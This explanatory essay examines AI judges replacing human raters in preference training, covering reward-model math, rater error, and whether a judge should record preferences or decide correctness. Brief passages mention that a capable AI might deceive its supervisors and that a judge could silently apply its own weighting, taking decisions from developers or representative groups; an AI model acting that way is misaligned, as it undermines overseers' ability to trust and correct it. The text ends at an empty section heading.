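# AI Judges Standing In for Non-Expert Human Raters: Recording Preferences or Exercising Judgement

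## Raters, reward models and AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores another model's answers, work that companies used to pay people to do. Those people are called raters, or annotators or labellers in much of the literature. After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model can continue text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Developers therefore add a stage in which the model writes answers, a rater or judge picks the better ones, and training pushes the model towards answers of that kind. This stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people pick the answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when an AI judge does.

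An AI judge can sometimes tell whether an answer is right when many human raters cannot. A developer who replaces raters with a judge must therefore decide whether it should reproduce the ratings they would have given or correct the mistaken ones.

For example, a user taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Answer A correctly warns that combining the drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, adds that the risk depends on dose and other conditions, and tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. Answer B cheerfully and dangerously assures the user that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and perfectly fine. A rater with no medical training picks B because it sounds friendly and confident. The same rater also prefers short answers on any subject.

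### From a comparison to a trained model

Feedback training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers go beyond imitation because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct text to copy. So the model writes two answers to one prompt, a rater picks one, and the choice is recorded as a preference label.

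Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of such comparisons, in which models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct and hedged, but anyone who follows the news could have judged this pair.

Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have tended to reduce the reply to a binary choice before training. If several raters saw the same pair, the developer also combines their labels, for instance by majority vote, which Coyne (2026) lists as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

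A label covers one pair, while training needs a score for any answer the model might write. The reward model supplies it. This is typically another language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

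P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model assigns each a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to assign the highest possible probability to the raters' actual choices.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so comparisons can show which of two answers ranks higher, and by how much, but not whether either is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

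Next, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the policy tends to learn answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty, τ × KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much on the quality of the labels.

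### Careless labels and shared mistakes

Bad labels come in two kinds, which affect the formula's results very differently. One kind is random error, for example from tired or careless raters. It shrinks the fitted gap between two answers but preserves their order, provided that fewer than half the labels are flipped and there are enough labels. Suppose that careful, informed raters would pick A, the warfarin warning, 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, A's share of wins falls to 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or 59%, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.37, with A still ahead.

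Suppose instead that 60% of raters believe over-the-counter painkillers are safe with anything. They pick B and the other 40% pick A. The fitted gap is now −0.41, so B ranks above A. Collecting more labels increases confidence in this wrong answer. With 100 labels, A's measured share could easily fall anywhere between 30% and 50%, while with 10,000 it will be within about a point of 40%. Majority voting does not help either. A majority of eleven raters is right about 92% of the time when each errs independently 30% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when the raters are drawn from a population in which 60% hold the mistaken belief.

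The last stage of training then amplifies whatever ranking of answers it receives. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that, under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales. A toy policy, for example, might be able to give only A or B and start at even odds.

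| Labels | A wins | Fitted gap | Policy gives A (τ = 0.5) | Policy gives A (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73% | 1.00 | 88% | over 99% |
| 30% flipped at random | 59% | 0.37 | 68% | 98% |
| 60% of raters share a mistake | 40% | −0.41 | 31% | 2% |

A smaller τ lets training change the policy more. This nearly cancels the effect of the random flips, but with the shared mistake it leaves a policy that almost never gives the correct answer.

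*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the true reward in two datasets from Adroit, a simulated robot hand, and finds that 60% of the labels in one and 55% in the other contradict the reward. In a separate test on simulated four-legged robots, with labels corrupted on purpose, every preference-based method got worse as the error rate neared 50%. The Adroit disagreements can be counted because the simulator has a built-in reward formula, but counting them doesn't show whether people misread the movements or cared about something the formula leaves out.

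For chat models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the warfarin problem "confidence bias", meaning that raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. It suggests fact-checking, expert labels and grounding answers in retrieved sources. It does not suggest drawing more labels from the same pool of raters, which the arithmetic above shows would not help.

### Who the raters are

Most raters work through intermediaries. The Dutch research group SOMO counted almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling (cited in Arends, 2026, *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*). Some are outsourcing firms with offices, such as Sama in Nairobi, which made more than 1,000 people redundant in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. Others are platforms that pay contractors by the task. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly batches, with much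 of the early data thrown away. Ordinary users also rate answers when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which they prefer.

In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, described a change in the rules for contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini models at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. They had been allowed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. Under new guidance, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better placed to do it.

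Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. If this is true, the case concerns how Google evaluated Gemini and does not show that novices' labels were used directly to train a reward model.

Google's defence makes a sensible point, that nobody is unqualified to judge everything. A rater is unqualified on a particular point if they lack the knowledge, time or means to tell which answer is better on it. The rater in the warfarin case can judge which answer is clearer but has no idea which is true. A single overall preference combines clarity and truth. A note admitting ignorance helps only if it stays attached to the label, and a binary choice cannot record it.

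Since then, some of the money has moved to specialists. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 generalist annotators, about a third of its team, and promised to increase its number of specialists tenfold, according to Observer's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Redefining Data Annotation* (2025). The specialist jobs paid $45 to $100 an hour, and those in science and engineering required an advanced degree or an olympiad medal. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* adds that medicine was among the fields and that AI systems were gradually taking over the cheap mass labelling. But four months after its merger with SpaceX, xAI paused hiring specialists, at least partly because its personnel department could not keep up, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*.

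The broker Mercor has grown faster. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) profiles an emergency physician who grades medical answers through the company, using a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) that its experts write together. In February 2026, Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day. By August, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026). Medical questions, such as one about warfarin, are now more likely to reach a rater who can answer them.

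Credentials cover only the knowledge part of the definition, though. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A pharmacist with ninety seconds may be in much the same position as a layman. A company spokeswoman also admits in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that some of Mercor's contractors have been caught using AI to critique the AI, so a label that a developer bought as human may have come from an AI.

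### Where an AI judge comes in

A judge can enter the pipeline at two places, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried both at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In the first, the judge replaces the rater and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. The prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text, the two candidate answers and finally a request for the preferred one. The researchers used the probabilities that the judge assigns to replying "1" or "2" as a graded label, such as 60/40, instead of recording only its choice. Language models tend to favour answers in a particular position, so the researchers ran every pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results. A reward model then learns from these labels as it would from human ones.

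An AI judge can also replace the reward model later in the process, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. This requires a call to a large model for every answer, but it avoids a known weakness of reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like them.

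Either way, the judge may work from written standards. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the 2022 method that gave RLAIF its name, the judge chooses which of two answers better fits a set of principles, such as truthfulness. More recent systems generate a separate rubric for each prompt.

Developers use judges mainly because they are cheap and fast. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and that a synthetic one costs 1 to 2 cents, including generating the conversation. Expert labels can cost far more. Mint reports that dermatologists on Mercor can earn up to $250 an hour, or $25 a label at ten comparisons an hour. The quality of AI feedback has mattered too. In *Lecture 7* of his course on RLHF, Lambert dates usable AI feedback to GPT-4-class models and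 says that it eventually became the default. Leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models.

Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. In terms of the table above, raters flip labels at random and judges share mistakes. The claim about AI labels holds up well, since a single judge labelling a whole dataset is the extreme case of a shared mistake. Banerjee and colleagues had their judge vote 32 times on each pair and took the majority. On helpfulness, the votes matched the eventual majority 92% of the time, so the judge was consistent, but they rightly warn that consistency is no evidence that it reflects human preferences. The rule understates the bias in human labels,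 because laypeople who all fall for a confident tone are biased in the same way that judges are supposed to be.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure how closely an AI judge follows human raters by having both label the same pairs and counting how often they agree. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with 68% of 155,577 human choices from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots.

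A raw percentage flatters both sides, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. If the Arena choices split evenly between the two answers, 68% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36. Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness test, two human annotators agreed on 80% of comparisons with a kappa of 0.58, while two AI judges agreed on 84% with a kappa of only 0.44. The AI judges' verdicts were more lopsided, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each pick the same kind of winner roughly five times in six, they will agree about 71% of the time by chance.

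Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also allows for more than two raters, works with missing labels, and can penalise large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of variation that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise.

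All of these measures compare one set of opinions with another, and none of them measures whether the opinions are correct. If 90% of raters choose the dangerous warfarin answer, two raters picked at random will agree 82% of the time. The 32% of Arena choices that the judge did not match could reflect the judge's errors, the visitors' errors, or differences of taste.

### Two standards for one verdict

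Whether a mismatch between the judge and the rater is the judge's error depends on the judge's purpose. A *recording judge* is wrong when its verdict differs from what the rater would say. If the verdict should instead reflect what is true or what serves the rater, regardless of what the rater would say, the judge is a *deciding judge*, and it is wrong when its verdict fails to do so. Theorists of political representation make a similar distinction between delegates, who vote as their constituents wish, and trustees, who use their own judgement.

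On the warfarin question, the rater prefers B, but A is the better answer. A judge that knows the pharmacology and can predict the rater's choice should still pick B if its job is to record the rater's preference, and A if its job is to decide which answer is better.

Suppose the same rater sees two correct answers, one of 40 words and one of 400, and picks the short one. The recording judge has to pick it too. The deciding judge most likely should as well, because a reader's taste in length is part of what serves that reader, though this might change if the short answer left out the bleeding risk. A judge that picks the long answer because it is biased toward length is wrong by both standards. The two jobs therefore call for the same choice here, unlike in the drug example, and a deciding judge can't ignore what raters like.

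Much of the technical literature adopts the recording standard without arguing for it. Lee and colleagues score their judge by how often its label matches the human one. Xia and colleagues define a judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from the human probability, and they use a small set of human labels to remove the difference. They assume that those labels are accurate. Given labels from the warfarin rater, their method would treat a preference for A as bias and correct it towards B.

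The wording of the prompt rarely settles which job the judge has. The simpler of the two instructions that Lee and colleagues tried essentially asks which response is better. Coyne observes that some questions to human annotators are general enough to fit several accounts of the annotator's role, and "which answer is better?" is one such question. Two developers could ask the same model this question about the same pair of answers and both get the verdict A. If the rater chose B and a pharmacist favours A, the developer who checks verdicts against the rater's labels would record an error, while the one who checks them with the pharmacist would record a success. A developer who wants one job in particular can ask for it, with "which answer would this rater choose?" or "which answer is medically correct?"

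## What a rater's judgement is supposed to count for

The developer who checks an AI judge against the rater's label and the developer who checks it against a pharmacist disagree about why anyone asked the rater. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons. Under *extension*, the rater applies the developer's view to cases the developer has no time to look at. Under *evidence*, the rater's answer is evidence of either a fact (whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin) or what a community thinks (whether a joke is offensive). Under *authority*, the raters are a representative group entitled to settle the matter.

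The rater's role determines how the developer should treat a disagreement between them. If the rater is an extension of the developer, the rater has made a mistake and the developer can overrule it. If the rater is a witness, the disagreement is a reason for the developer to think again, though better evidence may outweigh it. If the rater has authority, the developer has a reason to act on the rater's decision even while believing it wrong, much as an official has to apply a law she would have voted against.

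Each role calls for different raters, different questions and different checks. Coyne's recommendations come to roughly this:

| Role | Who is qualified | Typical question | How to check labels | How to combine disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the developer's gold labels, or raters with each other | One verdict, with dissent treated as noise |
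| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | Usually one verdict, by majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both checks | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both checks | A question of fairness, with majority rule as the default |

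Gold labels, which are answers the developer writes in advance, make no sense as a check on a poll or a vote, because a developer who already knew the right result would not need to hold one. High agreement among raters doesn't show that a poll or vote is accurate either, because a representative sample of an evenly split community should also be evenly split.

### Extension at OpenAI

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is Coyne's main example of extension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label its data. To choose them, the researchers labelled some examples themselves and tested how often each candidate agreed with them on flagging sensitive text and on ranking answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% for both. Once the work began, the researchers wrote the instructions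 and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

The researchers told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A rater could therefore give the same pair of answers opposite labels in the two phases without changing their mind about either answer.

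The researchers also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that this taught the model to hedge too much. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. The raters seem to have faithfully applied the developer's view, including a part that worked out badly.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety, checked its labels even more closely. A quality-control team compared them with the researchers' standards, and a batch needed at least 90% agreement to pass. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

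Detailed instructions can produce this sort of agreement even on contentious questions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. If the aim is extension, the last result is a success even if the guidelines are wrong about what is hateful.

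Using raters to extend the developer's view also assumes that the developer has a single view. Ouyang and colleagues report that in earlier OpenAI work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The tasks differ, but a contractor who just passed the 75% cutoff may have agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

### Evidence at Anthropic

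Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did nearly the opposite that year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They chose workers mainly for their writing, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge it well. They did not filter workers for agreement with their own judgements, and later found that the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

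Coyne reads this as an evidence pipeline, which fits what the researchers intended. The labels are decent evidence of what a small group of articulate crowdworkers liked, but much poorer evidence of what was true. When the team reviewed its most prolific workers, about twenty people accounted for roughly 80% of the data. Writing well also didn't qualify them to judge answers about pharmacology. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing dead links, which they could have caught by clicking on them.

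### Authority and the simulated jury

Coyne cites as authority a system that judges whether online comments are toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) started from 107,620 comments, each scored by five people, who disagreed 36% of the time about whether a comment was toxic. The researchers trained a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, whereas ordinary training would follow the majority. Whoever runs the system specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four racial groups. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and returns the median of those averages.

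The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed sixteen of these juries. Compared with the original raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They reversed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions, and the reversals tended to involve divisive comments.

Coyne counts this as authority because the result depends on who is on the jury, but it fits his own account awkwardly. He says people gain authority as raters by being a random or representative group, and the developer has to consent to their having it. Here the person running the system picks the jurors, and can pick again after seeing how they would vote. Gordon and colleagues themselves warn that an operator could leave out a relevant group, or use the jury to avoid blame for moderation decisions. The moderators also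 gave mixed reasons. Seven gave groups more or less of a voice according to their experience or knowledge of the issue, which is a reason to trust someone as a witness. Six pointed to marginalisation or past harm, which is closer to a reason for giving someone a vote.

### Mixtures that defeat themselves

A rater's judgement cannot both have its own authority and serve as an extension of the developer's judgement. Raters with authority have to be independent of the developer, and screening them for agreement with the developer removes that independence.

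The same screening distorts evidence about a community's views. Suppose 30% of a community finds a certain word offensive, and these people match the developer's gold labels 70% of the time, while everyone else matches them 80% of the time. A 75% cutoff on a long test removes nearly all of the 30%, so almost none of the remaining raters say the word is offensive.

Extension and evidence usually conflict because they set different targets, and a rater cannot aim at both when the developer is wrong. Coyne allows one exception, when the developer wants to get the facts right or follow the community's standards. A rater who does so is then also carrying out the developer's wishes, and the developer should hire raters for their knowledge or representativeness. Evidence and authority combine more easily. In an example Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund, people accept a jury's verdict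 partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because jurors come from the public at random.

Some of Coyne's charges against real pipelines are debatable. He faults OpenAI for asking candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise, which looks like recruiting witnesses for a job that was supposed to be extension. But Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were sensitive to different groups' preferences, which seems to fit the exception. A bigger problem is that the researchers wrote the gold labels for sensitive speech themselves, so a candidate who spotted an insult they had missed would have lost marks. Coyne also says that Anthropic diluted its crowdworkers' judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

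His worry about responsibility is more persuasive. A company that advertises independent raters, but screens them for agreement with its own staff, can present its own choices as the raters'. OpenAI avoided this by saying it did not claim that its researchers, contractors or customers were the right source of preferences.

### Putting an AI in the rater's place

Under extension, an AI judge that applies the developer's view more accurately than the raters did is a better tool. Replacing the raters takes away nobody's say, because their own opinions never counted. The developer can test the judge as OpenAI tested its contractors, by comparing its verdicts with the researchers'.

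Replacing human raters with an AI judge can still have a practical drawback, because raters who argue or ask questions reveal gaps in the rules. In the first two weeks of *BeaverTails*, crowdworkers disagreed about topics such as gun control and about how far a wrong answer counts as harmful, and the researchers realised that their criteria were too simple. If a single AI judge had labelled everything consistently, they might have missed the problem.

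In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges in court, who extend rules and precedents to new cases. When the precedents support several answers, a court must appeal to something like justice or policy to choose between them, and people can reasonably ask whose values it is using. An AI judge faces the same difficulty when the developer has never thought about the case. It has no developer's view to extend, so its answer comes from whatever it absorbed in training.

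Coyne sees two roles in Constitutional AI, where the judge applies written principles. Choosing the principles is extension, because principles specific enough to be useful carry some of the developer's preferences. He argues that when the model decides whether an answer breaks a principle, it supplies evidence from its training text about what the words mean and how people apply them. He notes that mixing the two roles is often incoherent with human raters, but it seems workable here if the developer fixes the question and the model only answers it. However, nobody chose the writers of the training text for their expertise or as a sample of any community, and Coyne leaves open whether the model's verdicts reflect moral thinking, community standards or some of each. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles, so the AI extends that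 group's judgement instead of the developer's.

If raters are there to provide evidence about facts, their judgement should count according to how accurate they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people and an AI with a search engine check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the people 75.1%. A majority vote among the people, with five or six ratings per sentence on average, was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters probably shared many of their mistakes. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

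Providing evidence about a community's views is harder to delegate to an AI judge. A person can provide it by accurately estimating what the community thinks or by being part of a representative sample of it. An AI judge can only estimate, and the developer needs a sample of actual people to check how accurate its estimates are.

If a rater's judgement counts because the rater has the authority to decide, being better informed does not give another judge that authority. A pollster who can predict every seat correctly does not get to appoint the parliament. Jury learning comes close to doing this, since it predicts how jurors would rate a comment they have never seen and counts those predictions as their votes. For the juries that moderators designed, its predictions missed individual jurors' scores by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but even perfect predictions would give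 the jurors no chance to deliberate or refuse.

This objection applies to few of the raters in the pipelines above. Forty contractors screened for agreement do not represent the public, and neither do twenty crowdworkers chosen for their writing, so they had no authority to lose by being replaced with an AI.

### The drug question and a song lyric

The warfarin question is factual, so the unqualified rater's vote for B should count for almost nothing, and the verdict of a judge competent in pharmacology should replace it. Coyne puts checks on medication doses in the same category.

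Extension gives the right answer only if the developer either knows the pharmacology or wants raters to find out the truth. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations suggest that it wanted raters to find out the truth. They listed medical advice as a high-stakes area where raters should not trade truth for helpfulness, and the company generally told raters to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. But if the developer wrongly believed the drugs were safe together, a rater who literally tried to give the developer's answer would have to pick B.

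Authority cannot settle whether the drugs interact. Even if a perfectly representative assembly votes 60 to 40 for B, the patient is still at risk of bleeding. The assembly might, however, have a claim to decide whether chatbots should answer such questions or send people to a pharmacist. Coyne makes a similar point about the 2020 US election. Who won is a fact, but he thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot takes a stance or declines to answer. Because one conversation can involve several roles, he advises developers to collect separate labels for each quality.

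Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song that contains a slur, and the model can either print the word or mask it. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards. If 35% of a representative sample prefer the masked version, the developer should keep that figure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 35/65 split gives the masked version a score 0.62 lower than the unmasked one. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the label records only a win for printing the word and omits the 35% who preferred masking it.

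An AI judge could replace some of this polling if it estimated the 35% accurately. A judge that draws on greater knowledge of the slur's history to conclude that everybody ought to be offended hasn't estimated how many people are. Even the correct figure doesn't settle whether to print the word, because perhaps the people the slur targets should count for more. Ten of the sixteen moderators in the jury study gave priority to groups targeted in the comments they saw. The decision to give such priority belongs to the developer under extension and to a representative group under authority. A judge that chooses its own weighting without disclosing it takes the decision away from whichever of them should make it.

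### Are people right about their values by definition?

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a stronger claim for keeping people involved. Writing about how AI could help people supervise AI, they argued that human values define a "slice" of data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI. They expected AI to become good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but thought it unlikely to do so in completely new ones without consulting anyone.

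A commenter on the post said that assuming people are always right about their values is convenient and works on easy problems, but breaks down on hard ones. People answer differently in different contexts, so someone has to interpret their answers before acting on them. A person may also give an answer, then reject it when asked about it, and perhaps even say that some other process, such as an AI, would do better. If people were always right about their values, the answer and its rejection would both have to be right.

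The commenter also expected AI to become good enough to predict how a committee of human reviewers would vote on a proposal. If the prediction was accurate, the committee would not need to meet.

The authors conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and agreed that people can be wrong about what their values imply, for instance when they are short of time or expertise. But they argued that a value nobody holds isn't a human value, so people are the source of information about human values even when that information is hard to get. The commenter accepted this but disagreed about what to do next. The authors wanted to improve people's answers through deliberation, expert judgement and AI that points out inconsistencies. The commenter doubted that this would work, since people's conclusions shift with what they have read and how someone frames the question, and preferred to look for an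 account of human values that allows for the inconsistency.

Discussing the committee, the authors asked how anyone would know that the AI's prediction was accurate. They said people would have to keep checking what it had learned, because values change and a capable AI might deceive its supervisors. They accepted that people could check less once the AI had proved accurate.

This is a good reply, since the direct way to test a prediction of what people would say is to ask them. But it treats the committee as a source of evidence, and the need for more evidence shrinks as a track record grows. If an AI had correctly predicted what a hundred varied committees would say, there would be much less reason to convene another as a check. Someone who thinks the committee has authority would convene it anyway. The paper comes close to this position when it expresses reluctance to assume that the AI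 knows best and ignore people who disagree.

Jain and colleagues keep the phrase "definitionally more accurate" but apply it to human preferences instead of human values, which is easier to defend. The warfarin rater does prefer B and is well placed to report that, but the preference is not evidence that B is safe.

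## The mistakes raters make

A rater might pick the dangerous warfarin answer for any of three reasons. They may not know that the drugs interact. They may take the answer's friendly confidence as a sign that its writer knows the subject. Or they may have been taking both drugs for a week and like hearing that this is fine. With a pharmacist's note, raters would know about the interaction and would probably stop trusting the answer for its tone, but a rater who wants reassurance may still give the reassuring answer the higher mark.

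Ignorance alone does less damage than one might expect, because raters who guess at random only add noise. The wrong answer gets the most votes when ignorant raters all base their guesses on the same cue, such as a confident tone, or all enjoy the same flattery.

To show that raters picked the worse answer, a researcher needs a standard that doesn't come from those raters. Researchers have used answer keys, hidden software tests, and the judgements of specialists or of readers with unlimited time, and some of these are much more reliable than others.

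### Missing knowledge

Crowdworkers often differ from specialists on tasks that call for training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares the two groups' ratings of how well people express empathy. The median kappa between them was only 0.33, and crowdworkers gave higher average marks on 18 of 21 qualities. The paper attributes this to laypeople giving speakers credit for good intentions, while experts look at what they said. But the experts' standard comes from theories of communication, so a layperson who departs from it isn't wrong in the way that a rater who misjudges a drug interaction is.

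Some labels are mistaken. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked 46 texts on which at least one of two OpenAI models had disagreed with the annotators. It found that the annotators were wrong in 10 of the 35 disagreements with o3-mini and 13 of the 31 with GPT-4o. These figures do not give the annotators' overall error rate, because nobody rechecked the texts on which both models agreed with them.

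In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 chatbot answers for how well they supported the user's agency. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score (alpha 0.58) more closely than individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of the others (0.32). The researchers read through the disagreements between o3 and the crowd and tended to side with o3. They suspected that the crowdworkers knew too little or had spent too little time. However, the researchers had designed the benchmark, so they were not neutral.

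*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a small test at the Chinese company Baichuan in which two groups of people judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated staff with several rounds of annotation training, and the other was outside raters from the general public. They could call either answer better or declare a tie. The groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts only 4.5% of the time, so in most of their disagreements one group declared a tie and the other preferred one of the answers.

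The company then gave GPT-4 85 cases, picked mainly because the two human groups had disagreed about them. GPT-4 matched the trained staff on 64% and the outside raters on 44%. Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the earlier 70% and call it a drop in consistency. The comparison is unfair because the 70% comes from a general sample and the 64% from hard cases. The outside raters, by definition, matched the trained staff on none of the cases where the two groups disagreed. If GPT-4 matched the staff on 64% of the disputed cases and on, say, 85% of the rest, its overall rate would be about 79%, well above the outside raters' 70%. The company did not measure GPT-4's agreement with the staff on the undisputed cases, and the test had no answer key to show whether the staff were right.

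### Confidence, density and references

Raters who can't check a claim tend to judge it by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there.

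Factual errors count for even less in an overall preference score. In another part of the study, one group of crowdworkers scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 while a second group checked the same answers for ten types of error. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. Assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68, though good answers may also sound more assertive.

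Raters' first impressions also seemed to affect their other judgements. The researchers sometimes gave them an answer to a different question. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, though its facts were no worse than usual.

The researchers' own checks are a weaker standard than an answer key, and the chatbots they used are long out of date, but later work points the same way. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and overlooked contradictions and factual errors. The study is mostly a qualitative account of how a group of evaluators worked, and it doesn't measure how often a typical rater would be fooled.

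*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people with the reward models meant to imitate them. The reward models chose answers full of jargon or vague claims more often than people did. Some of the padding in a trained chatbot's answers may therefore come from the reward model exaggerating a mild human preference.

### What training does to raters' accuracy

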